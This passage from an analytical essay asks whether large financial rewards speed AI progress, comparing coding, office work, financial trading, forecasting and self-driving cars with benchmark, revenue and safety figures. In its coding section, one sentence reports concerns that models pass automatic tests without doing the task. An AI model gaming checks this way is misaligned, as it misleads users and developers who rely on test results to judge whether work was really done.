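| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | about $1.7 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | $4.73 billion |

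Income from coding was too small to have paid for the gains of 2024. The horizon grew twelvefold between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in the same month as the first preview of Claude Code, its first coding product. OpenAI had more revenue in 2024 but concentrated on consumers. Even in 2025, it expected only $1.8 billion of its $13 billion in revenue to come from selling direct access to its models, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor*.

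Customers seem to have come because the models had improved. OpenAI had half of the business market in 2023 but only 25% by late 2025, when Anthropic had 32%. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) credits the change to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* also says that Anthropic won business customers partly because it decided early to train its models for coding. Customers have continued to follow new releases, and models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. Some of that revenue probably came from customers who routinely move to the new version, but it shows how soon an improved model can start to earn money.

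This doesn't refute the claim, because people invest in the hope of future income. Anthropic's operating loss in 2024 was almost eight times its revenue, so investors who expected to profit from AI paid for most of its work. Their money bought the computing power and researchers that produced better models. It is much less clear that they were paying for coding in particular. An investor who expected AI to transform the whole economy would have funded the same company, and its researchers could have chosen coding for other reasons.

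Revenue could have had more effect once it became large. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but coding ability didn't obviously improve faster. On METR's measure, ability grew twelvefold from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about nine months, and the next twelvefold growth, to Claude Opus 4.6, took almost a year. The uncertainty in these figures is too wide to show that progress slowed, but there is no sign in them that it sped up as revenue grew. Progress might have slowed without the extra money, given the diminishing returns that Bloom and his co-authors found in other fields.

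Anthropic wasn't short of money in 2026 either. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion. Computing power was harder to get, and in its prospectus Anthropic warns of intense competition for it with larger companies, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future purchases, nearly all for computing. It could hardly have done so without rapidly growing revenue. But when chips are scarce, some of that computing power would otherwise have gone to competitors, so AI progress as a whole gains less than Anthropic does.

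### Three other explanations for the progress

Code is unusually easy to check, since automatic tests can score millions of attempts without anyone reading them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* notes that benchmark tasks are almost always cheap to run and score, and therefore easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Agents score much lower when people judge their work, which also supports this explanation. Customers want code that they can use and maintain, but models have improved most at the parts of programming that an automatic test can measure. Barber and Denain's interviewees also worried about models passing these tests without doing the task.

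Money may have sped up AI progress in software even if easy checking did too. Money attracts effort, and easy checking makes that effort more productive, so a domain with both should improve very quickly, as software has. But easy checking would have made coding attractive even with a much smaller market, as it did for mathematics.

Programmers have also published a vast amount of code online, often with its tests, corrections and discussions. This helps explain why language models could write simple programs before developers gave coding much special attention. It doesn't explain the acceleration since 2024 well, because GPT-4 could learn from public code too and still had a horizon of only 3.5 minutes. The amount of public code can't have grown nearly as fast as the horizon did over the next two years. Public code probably gave models an early start, and reinforcement learning then improved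 them further.

AI developers also want coding ability for their own research. Most work on AI involves writing programs and running experiments, so a model that does this well can help build the next one. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. At the prices Anthropic charges customers, its own use of Claude would have cost more than its staff from April 2026 onwards, not counting pay in shares. The value of that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about every month.

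These are the company's own figures, and they also advertise a product it sells. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or show how much of the code people rewrote before using it. The amount of code Claude writes also doesn't measure how much research it does. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that, by Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led only 26% of the company's AI research and development in August.

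Even so, the research motive looks strong enough to have directed effort toward coding without any outside customers. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that using AI to build better AI is Anthropic's main business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. But as with revenue, Claude's internal use became large in 2026, well after coding ability had begun to improve quickly, so developers must have been acting on what they hoped models would do for their research. The hope of revenue and the hope of faster research both favored the same training, so their effects are very hard to separate. A developer that wanted only to automate its own research would still have needed money for computing power, and much of that money would have come from investors who expected customers.

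### Paid programming jobs and their prices

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, links AI's programming skill more directly with pay. It contains more than 1,400 programming jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and lists what the client paid for each. The jobs were worth more than $1 million in total. In some jobs, the model writes code, for anything from small repairs to features worth up to $32,000. Experienced engineers triple-checked the tests that grade this code. In other jobs, the model chooses the best of several technical proposals, and the benchmark compares its choice with that of the manager who ran the original job.

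Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 26.2% of the programming jobs and chose the right proposal in 44.9% of the management jobs, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). It would have earned about $403,000, or roughly 40% of the total pay. That share falls between its success rates on the two kinds of job, as it would if price made no difference to its chances.

METR tested this more directly with o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found no significant correlation between a job's price range and the model's performance. METR had expected a correlation because SWE-Lancer requires much the same skills as other realistic programming tests, where how long a task takes a person usually predicts whether a model succeeds. METR doesn't explain the result, but one possible reason is that prices also depend on urgency, how many freelancers apply and how well the client understands the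 problem, none of which makes the code harder to write.

The result is weak evidence about whether money speeds up progress, since nobody suggests that OpenAI trained o1 on the expensive jobs first. It does show that forecasters can't simply assume AI will do the cheap work in a profession before the expensive work. Like the simulated cryptocurrency thefts, it is also a reason to distrust earnings as a measure of ability. A larger sample might still show a weak relationship between price and success.

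### Office work as a comparison

Office work is a better test of the claim because AI developers turned to it later. It also shows that market size didn't decide the order in which they took on coding and office work. Businesses spend far more on managers, accountants, lawyers and salespeople than on programmers, so a developer guided only by the potential reward would not have put coding first. Management is one of the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and METR notes that the benchmarks in its comparison mostly leave out management skills.

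AI was already improving at some of this work before the reported increase in spending. By March 2025 its time horizon for operating ordinary computer programs was far shorter than for coding, but METR found it was growing at a similar rate. That progress probably came from general improvements in the models and some direct training.

Progress on professional tasks then sped up. In September 2025, the same month as the report about Anthropic's $1 billion, OpenAI published GDPval, a test of tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers and financial analysts. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, from May 2024, matched or beat the expert on about 12% of tasks, and GPT-5, from August 2025, on about 39%. GPT-5.2 reached 71% in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026. The score rose by less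 than two percentage points a month between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and by about eight a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

Models also improved rapidly at finance over the same months. On OpenAI's internal test of junior investment bankers' spreadsheet work, GPT-5.1 scored 59% in November 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 68% in December and GPT-5.4 scored 87% in March. There is no score from before developers increased their spending, so we can't tell from these results whether progress in finance sped up.

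The timing fits the claim, but OpenAI wrote both tests and reported its own models' scores. Publishing GDPval also gave OpenAI's researchers a target, and a model can score higher on such a test by learning to format documents the way professionals like. The same models were also getting better at programming, which helps with spreadsheets and data analysis. To show that the spending mattered, a study would need to compare office tasks that developers trained on with similar ones they didn't, but developers don't publish which tasks they buy.

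Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, as a preview in January 2026, and says people adopted it faster than they did Claude Code at the same stage. But non-programmers still spend little on average, so developers must be training models for office work mainly for the revenue they expect later, as they did with coding in 2024.

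## Financial trading: the largest direct reward and the fastest-adapting opponents

If large rewards speed up AI progress anywhere, they should do so in trading. If a trading system predicts prices slightly better than other traders do, its owner can earn money the same day, and can earn more by trading larger sums. A computer can record the profit, so every trade seems to be scored automatically. The owner also doesn't have to win customers, unlike a company that sells coding or office software, which loses much of the software's value to its customers through competition.

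In public tests, however, most language models have lost money or earned less than someone who bought and held a broad selection of shares. It is hard to tell why, because a trader's profit depends on what other traders know, and luck can hide skill for years. Anyone whose system works also has good reason to keep it secret.

### Why a profitable signal loses its value

Economists call a market efficient when prices already reflect everything traders could know. Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that no market can be fully efficient if information costs money. If prices reflected everything, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who only looked at prices. Nobody would then pay for research, so prices couldn't reflect what it would have found. In their model, which they describe as having an "equilibrium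 degree of disequilibrium", prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, and those traders profit enough from the rest to cover the cost of their research.

To see how the gap closes, suppose traders can buy a signal that a share priced at $100 will be worth $101 tomorrow. Each trader who uses the signal pays $2,000 for it and buys 10,000 shares, which raises the share price by 10 cents. For simplicity, they all pay the final share price.

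| Traders using the signal | Price they pay | Profit each, before the cost of the signal | Profit each, after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.10 | $9,000 | $7,000 |
| 4 | $100.40 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 8 | $100.80 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 9 | $100.90 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |

Traders stop joining once there are eight, when the price is still 20 cents too low. Suppose better AI halves the cost of the signal to $1,000. If only one of the eight has the cheaper system, that trader earns $1,000 more than the others. Once they all have it, a ninth trader can join and break even. The gap shrinks to 10 cents, and the traders' combined profit before costs falls from $16,000 to $9,000. Better AI has made the signal worth less to the traders who use it, much as an attacker gains nothing when the defender improves equally.

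McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured this effect on real strategies based on 97 company characteristics that academics had found to predict share returns. The strategies' returns were 26% lower after the period the original researchers had studied, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that earned 10% a year in the original study would earn about 7.4% after the study period and 4.2% after publication.

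At least some of the first drop occurred because researchers had picked patterns that looked strong by chance. Readers of the published paper can't have caused that drop. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the strategy and traded on it. Returns fell less in shares that are risky or expensive to trade, which fits the argument that some profit must remain to cover costs.

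### How long it takes to recognise skill

Profit is quick and easy to measure, but it is an unreliable score. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the interest on a safe deposit, divided by how much its returns vary, and usually scaled to a year. As a rule of thumb, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of S needs about (2/S)² years of results before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A ratio of 1 takes four years, and a ratio of 0.5 takes sixteen. A contest of 50 trading days can only confirm a ratio of about 4.5 or more, far above what most professional investors achieve.

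Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, simulated a rally, a bear market and a crash to measure how much luck affects AI trading agents. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

Trading profits can be measured instantly, but they are a much poorer check on a model's decisions than this speed suggests, which also makes reinforcement learning harder. A correct program passes its tests every time, whereas a single trade's profit or loss is weak evidence of whether the decision was sound. A developer would therefore need far more attempts to learn which decisions were good. The supply of attempts is also limited, because there is only one history of prices and a model trained on it may remember the outcomes.

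### Reading the news for profit

Language models are better suited to reading text than to analysing prices. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked models whether each headline about a company was good, bad or neutral for its share price. The headlines covered 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024. The training data of the ChatGPT version they tested ended in September 2021, so it couldn't have included the price movements that followed the headlines.

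GPT-4's answers predicted the direction of the first price reaction on about 90% of days, measured across a portfolio of the shares in the news. Nobody could profit from that first reaction, because prices had already moved by the time anyone could trade, but they kept drifting the same way for a day or two. Buying the shares with good news and betting against those with bad news returned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. The drift was strongest for small companies and after bad news. Lopez-Lira and Tang say only traders with very low costs could exploit it.

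GPT-4, which had no specific training for this task, had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 over the whole period, compared with 1.66 for the older GPT-3.5. Most of the simplest models had negative ratios. GPT-4's better result looks like spill-over from progress in general-purpose models.

GPT-4's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang see this as suggestive evidence that investors were adopting language models and prices were adjusting to news faster. Part of the decline came too early for that explanation, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. Sharpe ratios over such short periods are also imprecise, and a figure for one quarter can easily be wrong by 4 in either direction. Still, a decline is what we would expect from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument. According to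 i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira later said the basic strategy had probably stopped working, though it might do better in less efficient markets.

### Historical tests and models that remember the answers

Researchers usually test a trading strategy by simulating it on past prices, so contamination is a serious problem when the trader is a language model.

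*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, a model whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared the agents' returns over six months of 2021 and six months of 2024, periods chosen because the market rose by almost the same amount in each (13.8% and 13.4%). The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period.

That drop alone doesn't prove contamination. Competition may have increased between 2021 and 2024, and McLean and Pontiff found a 58% decline in strategies that had nothing to do with language models. But Li, Zeng and colleagues also tested the models' memory directly. Three leading models scored between 85% and 93%, depending on the type of question, on questions about prices and market events from January 2022 to June 2023. When the researchers altered the news and prices they gave the agents, one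 agent still made the same prediction 82% of the time. Memory therefore probably explains much of the decline. The researchers overstate that decline by saying that returns collapsed to a statistical zero, since half of the return remained.

Another weakness is that these tests often cover only a few famous companies for a few months. FinMem's developers reported that their agent returned 62% on Tesla shares over about six months. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, repeated the test and got 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o. Both results still beat holding Tesla, which lost 20%, but they show that the original figure was not robust.

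They then tested FinMem and a second agent, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. They chose companies by fixed rules, including those that later disappeared from the stock market. On randomly selected companies, simply holding the shares returned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem. On shares selected because they had recently risen, FinAgent returned more than holding, 14.0% a year against 9.9%, but had a lower Sharpe ratio. Neither agent produced statistically significant alpha, which is the part of a return that exposure to the market doesn't explain. Both agents took too little risk when the market rose strongly and too much when it fell.

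The models did worse than an investor who did nothing, even though they could have benefited from having memorized some of those twenty years. They may have memorized less than the agents in *Profit Mirage* because the sample included many lesser-known companies. The study is weak evidence about newer models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

Wang's tests guarded better against agents relying on memory. The agents saw each headline only after the minute it was published, and they traded each period both with and without names. They bought the shares with the most positive news, but they earned just as much without the headlines. Their returns came mainly from beta, or exposure to the whole market, which an investor can buy cheaply through an index fund.

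### Live contests

Live contests avoid the memory problem because nobody knows future prices. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), Yu, Li and You gave 21 models simulated portfolios of 15 large American shares, and separate ones on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. In Alpha Arena, the start-up Nof1 gave each model $10,000 to trade with. The first season was in cryptocurrency, and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances. The next was in American technology shares, and a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports the results. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two much larger groups of agents. One traded users' real money in 12 small cryptocurrencies, and the other mostly traded simulated money at live prices.

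| Contest | Entrants | Period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveTradeBench, shares | 21 models | 50 trading days, August to October 2025 | S&P 500 up about 5% | all gained, by 3.6% on average |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | 21 models | same | starting balance | 4 gained; average loss 22% |
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | 6 models | about two weeks, to 3 November 2025 | starting balance | 2 gained; combined loss 30% |
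| Alpha Arena, technology shares | 8 models in 4 competitions | two weeks, to early December 2025 | starting balance | 6 of 32 results in profit; combined loss about a third |
| Real-money agents | 3,505 agents using one model | 21 days, February to March 2026 | none given | no sign of predicting price direction |
| Mostly simulated-money agents | agents created by users | June to August 2026 | ordinary human traders | lost money and did worse than the humans |

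All 21 models in LiveTradeBench made money on shares, but only four gained more than 5%, which is roughly what the S&P 500 index gained over the same weeks. Yu and colleagues give no benchmark portfolio in their main results. The best model, GPT-4.1, gained 6.25% and the worst gained 1.78%, a gap of about 4.5 points. Wang found a larger average gap between two runs of the same model. The two tests differ in length and market, but the LiveTradeBench ranking could easily be mostly luck. A model's ranking on a popular test of general ability had almost no correlation with its return on shares.

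Yu and colleagues also tested whether the models were merely guessing by recalculating each model's results as if it had acted several days late. Delay reduced returns on Polymarket by around 2%, so the models were responding to useful information there, although most of them still lost money. For shares, a two-day delay made almost no difference, which suggests that the gains came from owning shares while the market rose.

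Luck can't so easily explain the losses in Alpha Arena, where models lost money in 26 of 32 attempts at trading technology shares. ThinkAdvisor reports that the models traded too often. Given the same instructions, Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades, while the winner, Grok 4.20, made 158. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that Grok made money in all four competitions and gained 12% on average, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. If so, the other seven models made a profit in only two of their 28 attempts. Grok may have been skilled, but two weeks is too short to tell.

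Other contests had similar results. Flat Circle, a blog about AI, found at least one profitable model in each of 11 contests, but the median model made money in only two, according to ThinkAdvisor. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) cites an earlier live test, DeepFund, in which even the leading models lost money. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), a report on a live contest in American shares, describes a gap between models' ability to explain finance and their ability to trade.

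*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent return, but the result is weak evidence that language models can trade. The paper's simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. However, the account followed fixed fallback rules instead of the language models' advice, and it bought shares that had recently risen. It also fell further from its peak than the index fund did. When the researchers reconstructed what the models would have added, letting the models' views set the size of the investment gave a similar return to holding a constant amount of cash.

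### Three explanations for weak returns

The simplest explanation is that the models lack skill. Azhang says they are good at research but don't know how much weight to give each of the many influences on a share price, and that they mistime trades and invest the wrong amounts. A betting test supports this explanation. According to Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026), models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money betting on a simulated 2023–24 Premier League season, despite having detailed statistics on every team. Fees, borrowed money and too many trades are also enough to explain losses as large as those in Alpha Arena, even without clever rivals.

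Another possibility is that models have useful skill but other traders have it too. GPT-4 could read headlines well throughout Lopez-Lira and Tang's study, yet the profit from doing so fell. Researchers could test this explanation by tracking how well models predict the first reaction to news, which rivals can't affect, and the size of the later price drift, which they can. If the predictions stay equally accurate while the drift disappears, competition has removed the profit. If this explanation is right, a new model should also earn most in the weeks after its release, and in small markets with few professionals. If models lack skill, none of these patterns should appear.

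Successful systems may also be secret. Alexander Izydorczyk of NX1 Capital, who used to lead data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge. He added that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while", because trading on them makes more money than publicizing them. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, thinks the agents from public contests would do better inside a hedge fund, where they would have private research and cheaper trade execution.

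These are opinions from people in the industry, and the funds disclose little. ThinkAdvisor reports that firms including JPMorgan and Balyasny use AI for many other tasks, but that the industry still generally keeps a person in charge when real money is at stake. Doug Clinton, whose firm Intelligent Alpha runs a fund driven by language models, claims that models tend to get better at forecasting company earnings with each release. In his firm's test, ChatGPT got the direction right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. The public record could be too optimistic, because funds that sell AI-driven investing benefit from such claims, or too pessimistic, because funds with better systems benefit from keeping them secret.

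Several years of audited returns from funds that disclosed which decisions AI had made would largely settle the question, but a successful fund has little reason to publish them. Prices offer indirect evidence, since if they begin to react to complicated news within seconds, somebody must be trading on it, but that wouldn't show whether the trader used AI. Secrecy and competition can also both reduce the returns the public sees, because the rivals who take the profit may be the funds with secret systems. With either or both, AI would be better at trading than public returns suggest.

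### Forecasting without a market opponent

Forecasting tournaments partly test the first explanation. Entrants estimate the probability of events such as election results, and the organisers score them on accuracy. Unlike in trading, a rival can't make a correct forecast worthless by acting on it first. If AI systems did badly here too, lack of skill would be a good explanation for their trading losses.

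They did badly until recently. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which teams of the best AI bots compete with professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means that the two groups did equally well.

| Tournament | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
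| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals still had an advantage as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another test, which compared AI models with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). One AI system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

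On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of people and bots entered, though the world's best human forecasters may not have been among them. Metaculus's own bots ranked 37th, 23rd and 33rd in three earlier Cups, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, but they were simpler than the specialised bots that did best in September.

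As in hacking, the rewards for the particular task explain little of the progress. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them, in a contest where the human entrants shared a prize of only $5,000. The money that mattered most probably went into the general-purpose language models on which all these bots depend. Hindustan Times attributes much of the improvement to the companies that spend huge sums on those models.

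But good forecasting doesn't guarantee trading profits. If a market puts the chance of an event at 60% and a forecaster agrees, the forecaster may be highly skilled but has no reason to trade. To make money, a forecaster has to be more accurate than the market price. Some AI forecasters seem to do this on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch, the start-up that came fifth in the Cup, had gained 6% on $100,000 since June by betting where its AI disagreed with the price. A developer at another start-up, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That is an extreme case, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the report doesn't say how many of the bets the AI chose.

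Bots were still far behind professional forecasters in mid-2025, a few months before the LiveTradeBench and Alpha Arena contests, so lack of skill probably explains much of their losses there. It is a less convincing explanation for models released since early 2026. The agents that lost money between June and August 2026 are only a weak test of these newer models, because users designed the agents and many may have given them poor instructions. A better test would run the best forecasting systems for a year or more in both small prediction markets and large share markets, with an index fund for comparison. If the systems made money in the prediction markets but not in the share markets, competition would be the more likely reason for their weak returns on shares.

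## Self-driving cars: heavy investment and a long delay

Competition can't hide progress in driving as it can in trading, because a good driving technique doesn't become worthless when rivals copy it. The expected reward is also very large. McKinsey has estimated that the market for autonomous driving systems could be worth $400 billion by 2035, according to The Week. Yet self-driving cars arrived years later than their developers promised, and several of the companies that spent most on them gave up, which suggests that a large reward isn't enough to bring fast progress.

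### What the industry spent

*Gauging investment in self-driving cars*, from the American think tank Brookings, gives the best-known early figure. It lists more than 160 announced deals between August 2014 and June 2017, worth almost $80 billion. The total leaves out what companies spent on their own research, because they rarely report it separately. It includes acquisitions, though the price of an acquisition goes mostly to a company's former owners, not its engineers. The total could therefore understate or overstate the effort that went into self-driving cars.

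Later spending estimates cover different things. Transport Topics' *Driverless Car Development Taking Longer Than Anticipated* put development spending at about $75 billion by October 2022, while The Week gave $100 billion for 2010 to 2021. McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* gave a much larger sum, but another McKinsey article, *Looking under the hood*, shows that it includes chipmakers and driver-assistance systems.

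| Source | Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | almost $80 billion | August 2014 to June 2017 | announced investments, partnerships and acquisitions |
| Transport Topics | about $75 billion | to October 2022 | development spending by self-driving companies and suppliers |
| The Week | about $100 billion | 2010 to 2021 | spending by car and technology companies |
| McKinsey | $231 billion | since 2010 | disclosed investment in companies linked to autonomous technology |

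The second and third estimates come closest to measuring effort, although they differ. The higher one averages about $8 billion a year, which was an enormous sum for an AI project in the 2010s but only slightly more than Anthropic alone spent on computing power in 2025.

### Promised dates and what happened

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said in 2015 that fully functional self-driving cars were two years away, according to Gulf News' *The costly pursuit of self-driving cars continues*. A year later he called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem". Ford promised driverless cars for ride services by 2021 and put $1 billion into the start-up Argo AI. General Motors bought another start-up, Cruise, which had 100 robotaxis (driverless taxis) in San Francisco by September 2022 and planned to have 5,000, according to The Conversation.

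| Company | Promise or plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | full self-driving by 2017 | in 2021 its cars still had only simpler automation, designed for highways |
| Ford | driverless ride services by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in October 2022 |
| Uber | its own driverless cars | in December 2020 it in effect paid a competitor to take over the project |
| Cruise | 5,000 robotaxis | General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |
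| Apple | an autonomous electric car | Apple cancelled the project in early 2024, after about a decade |

Investors lost patience too. By October 2022, shares in the self-driving companies Aurora, TuSimple and Embark had each fallen at least 80% that year, Transport Topics reported. Intel cut its target valuation for Mobileye, its autonomous driving business, from more than $50 billion to about $16 billion in ten months.

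By then some experts had become very pessimistic. Chris Urmson, an early engineer on Google's project who now runs Aurora, said in 2021 that the change would take 30 years or longer. Some of this pessimism was about full automation, which no company has achieved. A fully automated car could drive anywhere a person can, in any conditions. The robotaxis now in service have high automation, which means they need no driver but work only in certain places and conditions.

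### Why rare situations matter so much

A self-driving car that handles ordinary traffic is not nearly safe enough, because it can drive well for months and still be more dangerous than a human driver. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the policy institute RAND, used American figures for 2013 of 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one reported crash every 526,000 miles and one death every 92 million.

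Much of the remaining danger comes from things that engineers didn't anticipate. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, found that its cars braked for spring blossoms, soap bubbles and road flares. A cyclist rocking back and forth at a red light in Austin confused one of Google's cars, and Volvo's engineers had trouble predicting how kangaroos would move, according to Brookings.

Each of these is rare, but there are many of them. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of hazard, and a car meets each kind once every 100 million miles. It will meet one of them every 100,000 miles, so a car that crashed every time would crash about five times as often as people report crashing. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, covers about 22 million miles a year. It would meet any particular hazard only once every four and a half years on average. Even if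 engineers taught the cars to handle each hazard the first time one met it, a third of the hazards would remain after five years.

A company with more money could run 1,000 cars and meet the same hazards ten times as fast. Progress would speed up less than tenfold, because engineers often have to solve one problem before they can see the next. Nathaniel Fairfield, a Waymo engineer who joined the project in 2009, told reporters that a car has to be pretty good at driving before it gets into the next most challenging situations. If the cars stop for soap bubbles, running more of them would mostly record more unnecessary stops, and engineers would learn little about how the cars would merge into heavy traffic.

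Mistakes on the road can also kill people, which is the biggest difference from programming. A coding model can fail a test a million times in training without hurting anyone. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. California soon revoked Cruise's permit to operate without drivers. Developers can't let cars learn from such failures as reinforcement learning would require, so they put paid operators in test cars and expand slowly.

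Simulation avoids the danger and lets a program practise one recorded event many times with small changes. But engineers can only simulate hazards that they have recorded or imagined, and they need a realistic model of how pedestrians and other drivers would respond. Most of the information for that has to come from real roads, where driving can't be sped up.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

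Even a car that is safer than a human driver takes a long time to prove it. If a fleet has a death rate of F per mile, the probability that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, a developer needs enough miles for this probability to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

For one death per 100 million miles, F is 0.00000001 and n is about 300 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the slightly higher rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

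A safe fleet can easily fail this test. A fleet with a true death rate 80% below the benchmark of one per 100 million miles would have only a 55% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death. After one death, it would need 474 million miles in total to show the same thing, and after two deaths about 630 million.

Other tests take longer. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a developer has to observe about 96 deaths. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a developer can estimate their rate sooner. The table shows the miles required at 95% confidence and the time a fleet of 100 cars would need to drive them.

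| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, if none occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Rate 20% lower than people's, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

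Several companies could have paid for the first of these tests, including the cars and fuel. Driving 300 million miles at 25 miles per hour takes 12 million hours. If a safety operator costs $30 an hour, wages come to $360 million, less than 1% of what the industry spent.

A company could pay for test miles, but it couldn't buy finished driving software to test. Engineers keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are only partial evidence about the new one. When an operator takes over to prevent a crash, the developer can't be sure the car would have crashed, although engineers can try to work out afterwards what it would have done. Until a car was nearly good enough to drive alone, there was little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars proving it was safe. By 2016, Google had a fleet of 55, and its cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous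 mode.

The same statistics slow down development. A programmer who changes a coding model can see within hours whether it passes more tests, but no realistic test fleet could confirm that an engineer's change to a car cuts deaths by 20%. Developers have to rely on more frequent events, such as minor collisions and operator takeovers, and hope that these predict rare serious crashes.

### Waymo's growth since 2020

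Google started its self-driving car project in January 2009. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. Its paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It was operating in 13 metropolitan areas at the start of September 2026 (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*) and in 15 cities by the end of October.

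Growth has been slower in California, Waymo's largest market. Waymo gave a record 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That was only 50% more than a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. The weekly average was only 8% above the best week in April. A forecaster who extended the national trend from March would therefore have greatly overestimated rides in California.

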